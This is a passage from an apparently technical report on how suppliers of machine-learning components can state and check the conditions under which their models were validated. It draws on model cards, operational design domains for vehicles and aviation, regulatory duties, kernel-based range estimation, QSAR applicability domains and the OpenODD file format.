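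The generated cards covered the range slightly better than the originals. They listed out-of-scope uses for 32 models instead of 29, and evaluation factors for 29 instead of 21. However, the judges checked only whether the files supported each statement, and a statement about unsuitable uses can be reasonable even if nobody has tested it. Software cannot recover tests that nobody ran or conditions that nobody recorded. *AIGen* (2026) reports this difficulty with a tool that writes AI bills of materials. The tool's developers rated 91% of 124 generated fields as good or perfect, but found that the limitations field often needed information from outside the project's files.

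### Fixed fields

Another remedy is to require every supplier to fill in the same fields. In the cards that Mamirov and colleagues collected, details about usage appeared under 97 different headings. They propose a common core of 20 to 30 machine-readable fields and a scoring scheme to encourage suppliers to complete them.

The scoring scheme would do little to help an integrator worried about range. It gives 3 points out of 100 for out-of-scope uses and 2 for a description of the inputs, but 45 for safety evaluations and critical risks such as biological weapons. It has no field for the conditions under which the developers tested the model. These weights may make sense for regulators of the most capable general-purpose models, but a supplier of an X-ray classifier could score well without mentioning the camera, the hospital or the patients.

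The wording of the fields matters too. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) tried to rewrite ten model cards and ten datasheets in three standard formats that engineers use for requirements. The documents were probably better than average, because the researchers looked for them in work that cited the original proposals. On average, 83% of the sentences in the model cards contained something relevant to requirements.

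Two of the three formats could not easily express limits. One of them, EARS, writes each requirement as a sentence with "shall", such as "the model shall accept images of this size". The card for Llama 2, a language model, states that its developers tested it only in English. Rewriting this as "the model shall be tested in multiple languages" turns a gap in the evidence into a requirement that nobody set. The third format, Volere, could hold all the relevant information because it has room for background facts and open issues as well as requirements. But it put quite different things, such as a restriction on training data and a choice of evaluation metric, in the same general category.

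A useful format needs separate fields for a component's requirements, which describe what it must do, and its validated range, which describes what someone has observed it do. Otherwise, an integrator may mistake a supplier's aims for test results.

### Cards with preconditions and postconditions

Arnold and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Gong and colleagues that model cards include preconditions for using the model and postconditions for its results, similar to those in design by contract.

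This works well for limits such as the 100 tokens, where a program can check every input. Many of the limits described so far concern proportions instead. For the invented vehicle classifier, where d is the fraction of daytime images, a contract might be

precondition: d ≥ 0.79; postcondition: accuracy ≥ 90%.

An integrator would have to check this precondition over many images. The postcondition is an average that holds only if the new day and night images resemble the test images.

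Writing the contract would still force the supplier to separate day results from night results, which most model cards don't do. But Garlington's objection to contracts for Ariane applies here too. A developer who never considered street lighting will not include it in a precondition.

### Duties in law

Suppliers decide what to include in voluntary model cards. Legislators and regulators have begun to require or recommend some of the same information, mainly for uses where errors can seriously harm people.

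The European Union's AI Act places duties on both suppliers and users of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 13 requires suppliers to provide instructions for use, which must include, where appropriate, specifications for the input data or other relevant information about the training, validation and test data. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, to the extent that they control those data. The two articles therefore cover the two kinds of information that the Ariane 5 project never brought together. But "where appropriate" gives suppliers considerable discretion, and neither article explicitly requires them to state how often each kind of input occurred in the tests.

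Under the Act's original timetable, both duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

From January 2025, a US federal rule on certified medical-record software required companies such as Epic to give customers specified information about the predictive models they supply with that software. This included the intended use, out-of-scope uses, the criteria for selecting the training data, and the relevance of those data to the setting where hospitals will use the model. A hospital could compare the last two items with its own patients before switching a model on. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements.

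In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI medical devices. It recommends that labelling describe the model's inputs, its development and test data, and its known limitations, and it includes a sample model card. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, even when final. Regulators have proposed changes to these rules soon after writing them, so an integrator should check which version is in force before relying on a supplier's legal duty to disclose a model's range.

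## How do road and air transport define where an automated system may operate?

With model cards, each developer decides which conditions to mention. Makers of automated vehicles instead use a shared list of conditions to write an operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions in which they designed a system to operate. The term comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering association SAE International. The British Standards Institution's glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the definition, which covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a defined area, in daylight and at up to 25 mph.

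J3016 also divides driving automation into levels. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering, speed or both while a driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over on request. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop without help. A Level 5 system would work everywhere, so its ODD would have no limits.

### The attribute tree

*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), the specification BSI published as PAS 1883, organises operating conditions into a tree with three main branches. "Scenery" covers everything that stays in place, such as road types, surfaces, junctions, tunnels and roadworks. "Environmental conditions" covers weather, particles such as fog and smoke, light, and radio and satellite connections. "Dynamic elements" covers other traffic and the vehicle itself, including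 its speed.

The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), keeps these branches and adds rules for writing down an ODD. BSI withdrew its own specification in March 2025 and replaced it with a guide to ISO 34503.

Many attributes are measured in units. Khastgir suggests calling rain light below 2.5 mm an hour and heavy between 7.6 and 50 mm an hour, and defines night as less than 1 lux of ambient light. Developers may choose other bands for rain, but they must state the period and area over which they measure it, because its intensity can change within seconds and over tens of metres.

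A developer who allows a whole category also allows all its subcategories. An operational design domain (ODD) that allows "rainfall" without a limit includes cloudbursts of more than 100 mm an hour. Under this rule, vague wording commits the supplier to more, whereas in a model card it has no consequences for the supplier.

The following sample is for an invented low-speed shuttle in a park. Most of its limits come from Khastgir's worked example, a trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The fog and speed limits, and the method of measuring rain, are invented.

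| Attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Paths shared with pedestrians | All public roads |
| Surface | Asphalt or paving, wet or dry, with cracks | Gravel, potholes, ice, flooding |
| Wind | Up to 15 m/s | Above 15 m/s |
| Rain | Up to 10 mm/h, averaged over one minute at the park's gauge | Above 10 mm/h |
| Snow and fog | Visibility of at least 500 m | Visibility below 500 m |
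| Light | Day and night | None |
| Other users | Pedestrians, cyclists, animals | Motor vehicles |
| Shuttle's speed | Up to 15 km/h | Above 15 km/h |

Khastgir's own version omits the vehicle's speed and the method of measuring rain, both of which the specification requires. It also does not mention fog, so a reader cannot tell whether the vehicle may run in it. A standard list makes such gaps easy to find, but only if someone checks the version against it.

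Limits can also depend on one another. In another of Khastgir's examples, a system may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. Such a rule doesn't fit in a simple checklist, so developers may need to write it in sentences.

### What an ODD does in practice

An ODD limits what the developers have to prove. The shuttle's developers, for example, do not have to prove that it can join a motorway. According to guidance from the University of York, the developers' safety argument must show that the vehicle drives safely under the stated conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If they cannot show this, they may have to restrict the conditions further.

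The ODD also helps developers select tests. The ISO standard requires them to check how much of the ODD their test scenarios cover. It also calls for tests outside the boundary, to make sure that nobody can misuse the system there. The shuttle's developers might test it in rain of 5, 10 and 12 mm an hour. At 12 mm, the shuttle should stop or refuse to start.

Khastgir describes what a vehicle can do when it reaches the edge of its ODD. It can continue in a restricted mode, for instance at a lower speed, or, if it has a Level 3 system, ask the driver to take over. Otherwise it performs a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a stable stop.

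ISO also defines a target operational domain, which describes the conditions where someone wants to use the vehicle. For a shuttle service, the manufacturer can write the ODD, and the city council can describe its streets and weather as the target domain. The standard recommends comparing the two before deployment. Nobody made this comparison for Ariane 5. ISO concedes that no practical ODD will cover everything that happens in the target domain, so the vehicle also needs a fallback.

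An ODD alone gives less assurance than a validated range because it states the conditions engineers designed a system to handle, and only tests show whether the system handles them. An ODD also need not state how often each condition occurs. The shuttle's ODD allows both day and night operation without giving their proportions, and the accuracy of the vehicle classifier in the invented example depended on those proportions.

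### From the vehicle to the learned component

Aviation took the idea of an operational design domain (ODD) from road transport and applied it to the learned component as well as the whole system. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) start from data to define an ODD, whereas developers of self-driving cars start from driving scenarios.

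The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar distinction in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). It asks applicants for an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed ODD for the learned component. Applicants must trace the component's parameters to any corresponding system parameters.

Some of the component's parameters have no counterpart at the system level. EASA mentions brightness, contrast and blur from vibration for a camera, and sensitivity and directionality for a microphone. The component's ranges can also be narrower than the system's. For instance, an aircraft might be cleared to fly in snow while one of its learned components is not. Occasionally a range can be wider, because including more extreme conditions may improve the model.

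The ODD then guides the rest of the component's development. Applicants collect data that match it, have experts review its parameters and ranges, and test the model's stability throughout it. They also test the model on out-of-distribution inputs and plan how to monitor the ODD in operation.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) interprets EASA's guidance as requiring proof that the evidence covers the whole ODD without critical gaps. This is demanding because ten attributes with four levels each give 4¹⁰, or more than a million, combinations, and each combination contains countless different images.

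An aviation ODD can also include how often each input occurs. Pai, who analysed the "No Entry" sign detector, defines an ODD as the description of a model's input space and considers a careful account of these frequencies a key requirement when defining one. An ODD written this way is much closer to a validated range, though it still needs test results.

These rules are unfinished. The concept paper is guidance, and EASA does not yet accept learned components in the two most critical categories of airborne equipment, because methods for meeting some of its objectives are not yet available. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, as AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported. A third version of the concept paper was open for comment until 12 August 2026.

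EASA expects industry standards to define the ODD's parameters. The main candidate is ARP6983/ED-324, a joint document by SAE and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards organisation. It describes a W-shaped process in which engineers design and check the model in the first half, then implement it on the aircraft's hardware and check it again in the second. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that regulators will accept compliance with this standard as a way of meeting their rules.

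The joint committee has existed since 2019. Its August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the document. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) already applies the draft to a model that estimates a helicopter's weight.

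### What "light rain" leaves out

EASA's extra parameters are necessary because an ODD for a vehicle describes the world around it, while a learned component receives only what the sensors deliver. Let c be the conditions around the vehicle, s the state of its sensors and X the component's input. The input distribution is then

P(X) = Σ_{c,s} P(X | c, s) · P(c, s).

A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) limits the operating conditions, c. It usually does not limit the sensor, s, or determine P(X | c, s), the distribution of inputs that a given sensor produces under given conditions. For example, "light rain" means less than 2.5 mm an hour, but a camera's pixel values also depend on drop size, streetlights, exposure time and whether there is a drop on the lens.

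Fog gives a simple example, because physics provides part of the missing link. Meteorologists can measure visibility as the distance V over which a beam of light fades to 5% of its original strength. If the fog is even, the share of light left after d metres is

T = 0.05^(d/V).

When visibility is 500 metres, the limit in the shuttle's ODD, about 74% of the light from a pedestrian 50 metres away reaches the camera. If a film of dirt on the lens lets through only 60% of that light, the sensor receives 44% of the original amount, as much as a clean camera would receive at a visibility of about 185 metres. Dirt and fog look different in a picture, so this compares only the amount of light. Still, the weather would be inside the ODD while the camera received far less light than its developers might have tested.

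Replacing the camera has a similar effect. Even if the park, the weather and the pedestrians stay the same, a different lens or sensor changes P(X | c, s), as the new type of camera did for the retinal models described earlier. Even visibility, Khastgir explains, is based on human sight, so it applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. For other sensors, the effect of fog depends on their wavelength and the size of the droplets.

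Engineers often bridge this gap with an assumption. Pai's analysis, for example, assumes that the camera works normally, is calibrated and is stably mounted. It also relies on pre-processing to keep the images seen in operation consistent with the training images. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they make the safety argument depend on maintenance and on software outside the model, so an integrator needs to know about them.

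Adding brightness, contrast and blur to the ODD only partly closes the gap. Two images can have the same values for all three even if only one shows a sign that appeared in the training data. EASA acknowledges that some parameters in computer vision need a semantic definition, based on what the image shows. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that engineers mostly use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) therefore uses data to define them.

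### Limits in a manual and limits in software

An operational design domain (ODD) protects people only if something keeps the system inside it. Khastgir recommends preventing drivers from switching on Level 1 and 2 features outside the ODD. For many driver-assistance systems, manufacturers have instead described the limits in the owner's manual and left drivers to decide whether to switch the system on.

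Tesla's instructions restricted Autopilot's steering function to motorways and similar roads without cross traffic, but the cars let drivers use it elsewhere. In two Florida crashes, near Williston in 2016 and in Delray Beach in 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. After the Williston crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla held that operational design domain (ODD) limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them.

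That argument fits the driver's legal responsibility, but it relies on the driver knowing and respecting the limits. Two later crashes show why this is a weak safeguard. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers collisions in San Antonio and Philadelphia in 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, struck stationary vehicles at highway speed. The reporter David Shepardson writes that three people died and that neither Ford driver tried to brake.

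BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on highways that Ford has approved, but it was much less strict about speed. According to Collision Repair Mag, drivers could set it to as much as 20 mph above the speed limit and could turn off automatic emergency braking. The investigators also found that Ford's driver monitoring did not effectively prevent distraction. The NTSB recommended that the US Department of Transportation issue guidelines for such systems, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do, which would make speed an enforced part of the ODD.

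Ford pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol and that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures. The alcohol makes it harder to say how much the design contributed to that crash. But a system can work as its manufacturer intended and still let people use it in conditions it cannot handle. These investigations do not measure how many crashes strict enforcement would prevent, since they cover only cars that crashed.

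### Robotaxis and closed roads

Robotaxis have no driver to read a manual, so their operators have to enforce the ODD. Waymo, the largest US operator, decides in software which streets its cars may use. This works well for fixed boundaries, because a car can compare its position with a map, but less well for conditions that change overnight.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could not recognise some freeway construction zones and ramp closures. The recall corrects the software without taking the cars back. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that cars had entered closed areas in San Francisco and Phoenix, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that they had driven past ramp-closure signs. Waymo continued its normal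 service on surface streets.

The correction does not seem to have solved the problem. Chen (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November, and that the company then announced a recall for driving into closed freeway lanes. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. A separate recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488.

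Roadworks are an attribute in Khastgir's tree, so an ODD can include or exclude them. Waymo's cars failed in closed lanes whichever it had chosen. If its ODD included closed lanes, the cars drove badly inside it, and if it excluded them, the cars did not detect that they had left it. More generally, the National Academies explain that a vehicle may need learned components to recognise fog or rain, and that errors by those components then become errors about whether the vehicle is inside its ODD.

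The ban on freeways avoids this difficulty because it excludes a whole type of road, which the cars can identify from a map. It also keeps them off freeways that have no roadworks. Ford could enforce a maximum speed just as easily, since a car measures its own speed without a learned component.

### What other learned components can use

Much of this method would work outside transport. A supplier of speech translation could list the languages, recording lengths and noise levels it had tested, and an integrator could describe its own users in the same terms. The rule that a broad claim covers every narrower category within it would also help, because a supplier that wrote "English" would have to cover Scottish and Nigerian accents or list the accents it had tested.

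EASA's division between system and component is useful in hospitals too. A hospital can describe its wards and patients, but a sepsis model also depends on how quickly laboratory results arrive and how staff record them, just as a vision model depends on the brightness and blur of camera images.

The tree itself is harder to copy. Cars from every manufacturer face the same kinds of roads and weather, so they can share one list, and instruments can measure most of the relevant conditions in standard units. No standard unit exists for how closely a doctor's notes resemble those in the training data. An essay scorer also cannot reliably detect whether a person or a language model wrote an essay, although that condition changed e-rater's accuracy considerably.

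Most road vehicles can also stop when they reach a limit. A rocket in flight has no safe place to stop, which is why the shutdown rule was disastrous for Ariane 5. A sepsis model can withhold a score, but the patient may still have sepsis, so the hospital needs another way to detect it.

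## Can the validated range be computed from the data?

Experts usually write an operational design domain (ODD) by choosing variables and setting limits for each one. A supplier that recorded its test conditions could instead compute a range from those records. It would still have to choose how to define the boundary, and the usual definitions give very different ranges for the same data.

### Four descriptions of a range

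Suppose a supplier has tested a driving system at up to 70 mph in dry weather but only up to 40 mph in heavy rain. If the supplier reports the validated range as the minimum and maximum of each variable, that range includes 70 mph in heavy rain, which nobody tested. It also excludes 71 mph on a dry road, where the system probably works as well as at 70.

A convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. It leaves out the untested combination of 70 mph and heavy rain, but it includes everything between the data points, whether or not it was tested. If a supplier tested a camera only in daylight and at night, the hull also covers dusk.

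A density threshold includes only conditions with enough records nearby, so it excludes dusk. It also excludes rare conditions that the component may handle well and includes common ones that the component handles badly. A full probability distribution describes how often each condition occurs. It has no boundary unless someone adds one, and any error in the frequencies affects the accuracy that an integrator calculates from them.

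### Missing variables and faulty records

Kaakai and colleagues took an early step towards basing the range on data. They describe an ODD by its parameters, the permitted values of each and, where relevant, how often those values occur. They then classify the data a component may encounter by where it falls in the space these parameters define. Their example is a component used during take-off at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few records of take-offs below sea level, so they limit the learned model itself to altitudes at or above sea level.

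Two of their categories contain data that no boundary can catch. "Novelty" data lie within every stated limit but should be outside, because the ODD leaves out a parameter. For the invented vehicle classifier, photographs of unlit roads would be novelty data if the ODD mentioned night but not street lighting. "Inlier" data are errors that look normal. For example, an altitude of 3,000 metres recorded as 3,000 feet would fall in the middle of the take-off range.

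### The kernel method

Kaakai and colleagues did not provide a way to calculate the boundary. Johann Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center do so in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. Their method treats each recorded condition as an anchor point and surrounds it with a kernel, a function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For one variable, the local affinity of a new condition x to the anchor xᵢ is

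αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²),

where σᵢ is the kernel's width. The method combines the local affinities into one value between 0 and 1:

α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x)).

The same formula gives the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. A condition therefore gets a high affinity if it is close to one anchor or moderately close to several. It counts as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold.

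With two anchors at 0 and 4 and a width of 1, the point 1 has local affinities of 0.607 and 0.011, which combine to about 0.61. The point 2 has a local affinity of 0.135 to each anchor, which combine to about 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 admits 1 and excludes 2, whereas a minimum-maximum rule admits both. The kernel method also admits −1, which lies below the lowest record but has an affinity of 0.61.

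The method calculates each kernel's width from the spacing of the anchors. An anchor with close neighbours gets a kernel wide enough to bridge the gaps, up to about 2.6 times the median gap when there are 1,000 anchors. An isolated anchor gets a much narrower kernel, so a single odd record adds little to the range.

Engineers may know that some recorded conditions are outside the ODD. The method finds the one with the highest affinity, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to that affinity, and repeats until all such conditions have affinities below a chosen cap. In the example, suppose 1 is known to be outside the ODD and the cap is 0.1. Halving the squared width of the kernel at 0 three times reduces the affinity of 1 from 0.61 to 0.03. But the kernel shrinks on both sides, so −1 also drops out of the range, although nobody has found anything wrong there.

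The last step sets the threshold using good records that the developers held out. They choose the largest share of good conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. With 999 held-out records and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the 100th lowest affinity among those records. A future condition from the same distribution then has at most a 10% chance of being wrongly excluded. This guarantee no longer holds if the distribution shifts, and it does not limit how many bad conditions fall within the range.

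### How well the kernel method works

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial ODDs with known boundaries. One consisted of two separate discs and another was shaped like a banana. They measured the overlap between the computed and true regions, where 1 is a perfect match. With 1,000 anchors and a threshold of 0.5, the kernel method scored 0.86 on the discs and 0.78 on the banana, compared with 0.49 and 0.34 for the convex hull.

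The hull is a weak baseline for such shapes. Ordinary kernel density estimation, which also adds up a kernel for each record, ranked points slightly better than the new method on all four two-dimensional test shapes. Christensen and colleagues claim reproducibility as their method's advantage, not better density estimates. The same records always give the same region, whatever their order, and a certifier can check that.

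Results were much worse in a test with five variables, where the region computed at a threshold of 0.5 included 86% of the test points outside the true region. Setting the threshold on held-out records largely fixed this. Across three artificial ODDs, including one with five variables, thresholds set this way excluded at least 93.6% of outside points.

The aviation case concerns a planned learned version of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. Christensen and colleagues used 622,110 anchors for its vertical component and 385,925 for its horizontal one, and compared the results with ODDs known from earlier research. With thresholds meant to exclude 10% of good records, more than 99% of the test points that the method admitted were inside the known ODDs. But it admitted only 59% of the inside points for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one, because the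 recorded flights did not cover large parts of the known ODDs. This is the right result, since a validated range should not include conditions without evidence. An operator would have to collect more data to use the system in the rest of the known ODDs.

They also cut a hole in the vertical data by removing all records in which two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other in height and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull included 54.7% of points from this hole, and the kernel method included 4.2%. Using the removed records as known bad points reduced the figure to 0.55%, but this required 62,192 bad records, far more than most projects are likely to have.

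### Adding frequencies

A region computed this way shows where data exist, so an unsafe condition in the records stays inside it, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge. The supplier could use as anchors only the conditions in which the component passed its tests, but the region still wouldn't show how often each condition occurred. The method merges repeated records because duplicates would distort the kernel widths. It keeps the counts separately, without using them to compute the boundary.

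In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) argues that an ODD must include these frequencies. The score depends on the mix, as it did with the vehicle classifier's day and night images. In his example, a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs scores 94% on a test set with nine cats for every dog and 86% when the proportions are reversed. At Germany's ratio of about three dogs to four cats, it would score 90.7%.

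Wiesbrock's remedy is to divide the ODD into classes, such as "black dog", and give each a probability. If 3/7 of the animals are dogs and 1/3 of the dogs are black, "black dog" gets 1/7. Testers then draw cases in these proportions, which lets them calculate how many they need. By standard statistics, 299 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but only if the cases were drawn in these proportions.

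A realistic ODD has too many combinations for anyone to estimate each probability separately. Wiesbrock therefore asks engineers only for the overall frequency of each feature and for simple rules about how features depend on each other, such as lower temperatures in winter. An algorithm then computes the remaining probabilities. He demonstrates this for automatic trains, using track types, signals and weather as features.

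Wiesbrock also proposes that engineers keep splitting each class of the ODD until the component is equally likely to fail on any case in it. For the vehicle classifier, they would have to split "night" into lit and unlit roads. He concedes that hardly anyone could do this systematically, but reports that even rough probabilities gave better results in his experiments than covering all combinations evenly.

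### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists have worked on this problem for longer. A QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationship) model predicts a property of a substance, such as its toxicity, from numbers that describe its molecules, called descriptors. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, companies can use these predictions to fill gaps in laboratory data if they can justify the model's validity.

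In November 2004, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development agreed on five principles for validating quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) models. The third requires "a defined domain of applicability", meaning the structures and predicted values for which the model achieves a given reliability. Unlike an operational design domain (ODD), this domain is therefore defined by how well the model performs.

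OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) does not prescribe a method for finding a model's domain. It tells regulators to disregard a prediction for a substance clearly outside the domain unless there is a valid justification for using it, and to look closely at borderline cases. It also notes that a narrower domain generally improves a model's measured performance, so a high score means little unless the domain is stated.

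Suppliers report the domain on a standard form, the Joint Research Centre's *QSAR Model Reporting Format* (2008). Four fields cover the description of the domain, the method used to assess it, the software and the limits. Another field is for stating whether the external test data are numerous enough and represent the domain. Few model cards report this. The form does allow "no information available" as an answer. A second form covers each individual prediction, and the OECD has since added a third for results that combine several predictions.

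One common way to define the domain is leverage, which measures how far a substance is from the centre of the training data. If x is the list of its descriptors and X the table of descriptors for the training substances, the leverage is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

Chemists usually treat a prediction as doubtful if its leverage, h, exceeds 3(p + 1)/n, where p is the number of descriptors and n the number of training substances. Leverage cannot detect a gap in the middle of the data. With centred data and records at 0 and 4, it would be lowest at 2, the point between them farthest from either. Measuring the distance to the nearest training substances can detect such a gap.

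### Does error rise outside the domain?

*Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) tested several methods of defining a model's applicability domain on models that predict how strongly chemicals accumulate in living things. The table shows results for one model with five descriptors and 378 training substances. The first test set had 95 substances chosen at random from the same collection, and the second had 108 from another source. "Extra error" is the typical error outside the domain minus the typical error inside, in powers of ten.

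| Method | First set: outside | First set: extra error | Second set: outside | Second set: extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | 0% | | 2% | 1.80 |
| Convex hull | 23% | −0.05 | 29% | 0.37 |
| Distance from the centre | 6% | −0.17 | 5% | 0.16 |
| Distance to five nearest neighbours | 7% | 0.03 | 10% | 0.94 |
| Density | 31% | 0.16 | 43% | 0.37 |

On the first set, being outside the domain made little difference, and two methods excluded substances that the model predicted slightly better than the rest. On the second set, errors were larger outside the domain for every method. The 1.80 for the minimum-maximum rule comes from only two substances. The nearest-neighbour method gave the best compromise, achieving most of the density method's improvement while excluding 11 substances instead of 46.

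The convex hull excluded almost a quarter of the first set without any benefit. In two dimensions, its main fault was that it admitted too much, but with five descriptors and only a few hundred training substances, many ordinary new substances fall just outside it.

Most later studies also found that error rises outside the domain, but some of the differences are less certain than they look. *ERβ-Score* describes a model for finding drugs that act on an oestrogen receptor. Its AUROC was 0.87 inside the domain and 0.41 outside, but only 23 substances were outside. In *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data*, the typical error was 0.435 inside and 0.960 outside. But four of the 13 substances outside had been put there because their errors were large, so the comparison is partly circular.

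The software VEGA, which the European Chemicals Agency has used for screening, measures similarity and also checks whether the model was right about the most similar substances that laboratories have tested. Danieli, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *The VEGA Tool to Check the Applicability Domain Gives Greater Confidence*, found that predictions inside the domain defined by these checks were usually the most accurate, though some of the models had fewer than ten test substances. VEGA gave the prediction for one industrial chemical, diethylnitrosamine, a low score because the similar substances lacked its nitrosamine group. That prediction was wrong by a factor of about three.

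Distance explains only some errors, because a model can also misclassify a familiar kind of substance that lies close to the border between two classes. Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, compared distance measures with the classifiers' confidence, using six types of classifier and ten datasets. On average across the datasets, no distance measure separated reliable from unreliable predictions better than confidence did. But the test substances were mostly drawn at random from the same datasets as the training substances, so few were unfamiliar. The study therefore provides little evidence about distribution shift, which is the main reason to state a range.

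Distance is more useful when developers link it to error. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calculates distance from the density of the training data and provides tools for choosing a cut-off. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) applies this method to a search for new materials and sets the cut-off where a scaled measure of the model's error reaches about 0.5. An integrator can interpret this cut-off more easily than a density value alone.

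### Images and text

These methods work best with a few meaningful variables, such as altitude and speed or a handful of chemical descriptors. Images and text don't come with such variables. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and no single one measures a property such as street lighting. Moving the camera slightly changes most of the numbers even though the scene stays the same, so the distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two photographs are.

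Developers can instead compare a neural network's embeddings of the inputs, as search models do with texts. *PROFIS* does this for molecules, measuring how close each one's embedding is to those of its three nearest neighbours in the training data. A supplier could also use the embeddings of its test photographs as anchors for the kernel method. But embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, and the kernel method was sensitive to its settings even with five dimensions.

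The network may also discard the feature that matters. If the vehicle classifier gives a photograph of a lorry on an unlit road almost the same embedding as one of an empty street, the lorry photograph will lie well inside the computed range and the classifier's answer will be wrong. A separate network might distinguish the two images, but it would have its own training data and limits. Christensen and colleagues left neural networks out of their comparison because a learned detector "would itself require another ODD".

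A supplier can test a representation by leaving some known conditions out of the anchors, such as unlit roads or a second type of camera. Photographs taken in those conditions should fall outside the range, and the component's errors should increase with distance from the anchors. This test can reveal a bad representation, but only for conditions that someone thought to leave out.

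## Can an integrator check a supplier's stated range by machine?

A validated range helps an integrator only if somebody compares it with the conditions in which the product will run. Two files could make this comparison routine. The supplier's file lists the conditions in which tests showed that the component works. The integrator's file describes the target operational domain, where the finished system will run. If S is the set of conditions in the supplier's file and T the set in the integrator's, the component is suitable only if

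T ⊆ S,

which means that every condition in T is also in S. Anyone can compare two speed limits by eye, but a description of roads, weather and traffic can have hundreds of entries, some of which depend on others.

### ASAM OpenODD

The main format for such files is OpenODD, which is meant to let people share, compare and reuse operational design domains (ODDs). It comes from the Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems (ASAM), a non-profit whose members include carmakers, suppliers and toolmakers. ASAM (2025) released the current version, 1.0.0, on 3 April 2025 and offers it for free.

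OpenODD complements ISO 34503, which contains the shared tree of road, weather and traffic attributes. According to ASAM, the ISO standard is written in structured natural language for human readers, while OpenODD is mainly for computers. An OpenODD file can take attributes from the ISO tree and add others. It can be a spreadsheet, a script in ASAM's language for test scenarios, or a YAML file, which is plain text with a name and a value on each line. Software can convert one form into another.

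Before writing the standard, ASAM published a concept paper that explains what such a file has to express. Numerical attributes need ranges and units, and others need lists of categories. Conditional rules connect attributes. In the paper's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 80 km/h but only 40 km/h in heavy fog, or may use motorways only when there is no rain. Whoever writes the file also chooses how to treat attributes it does not mention. In permissive mode they are inside the ODD, and in restrictive mode they are outside. A supplier describing test evidence should use restrictive mode, because otherwise every condition it forgot would count as tested.

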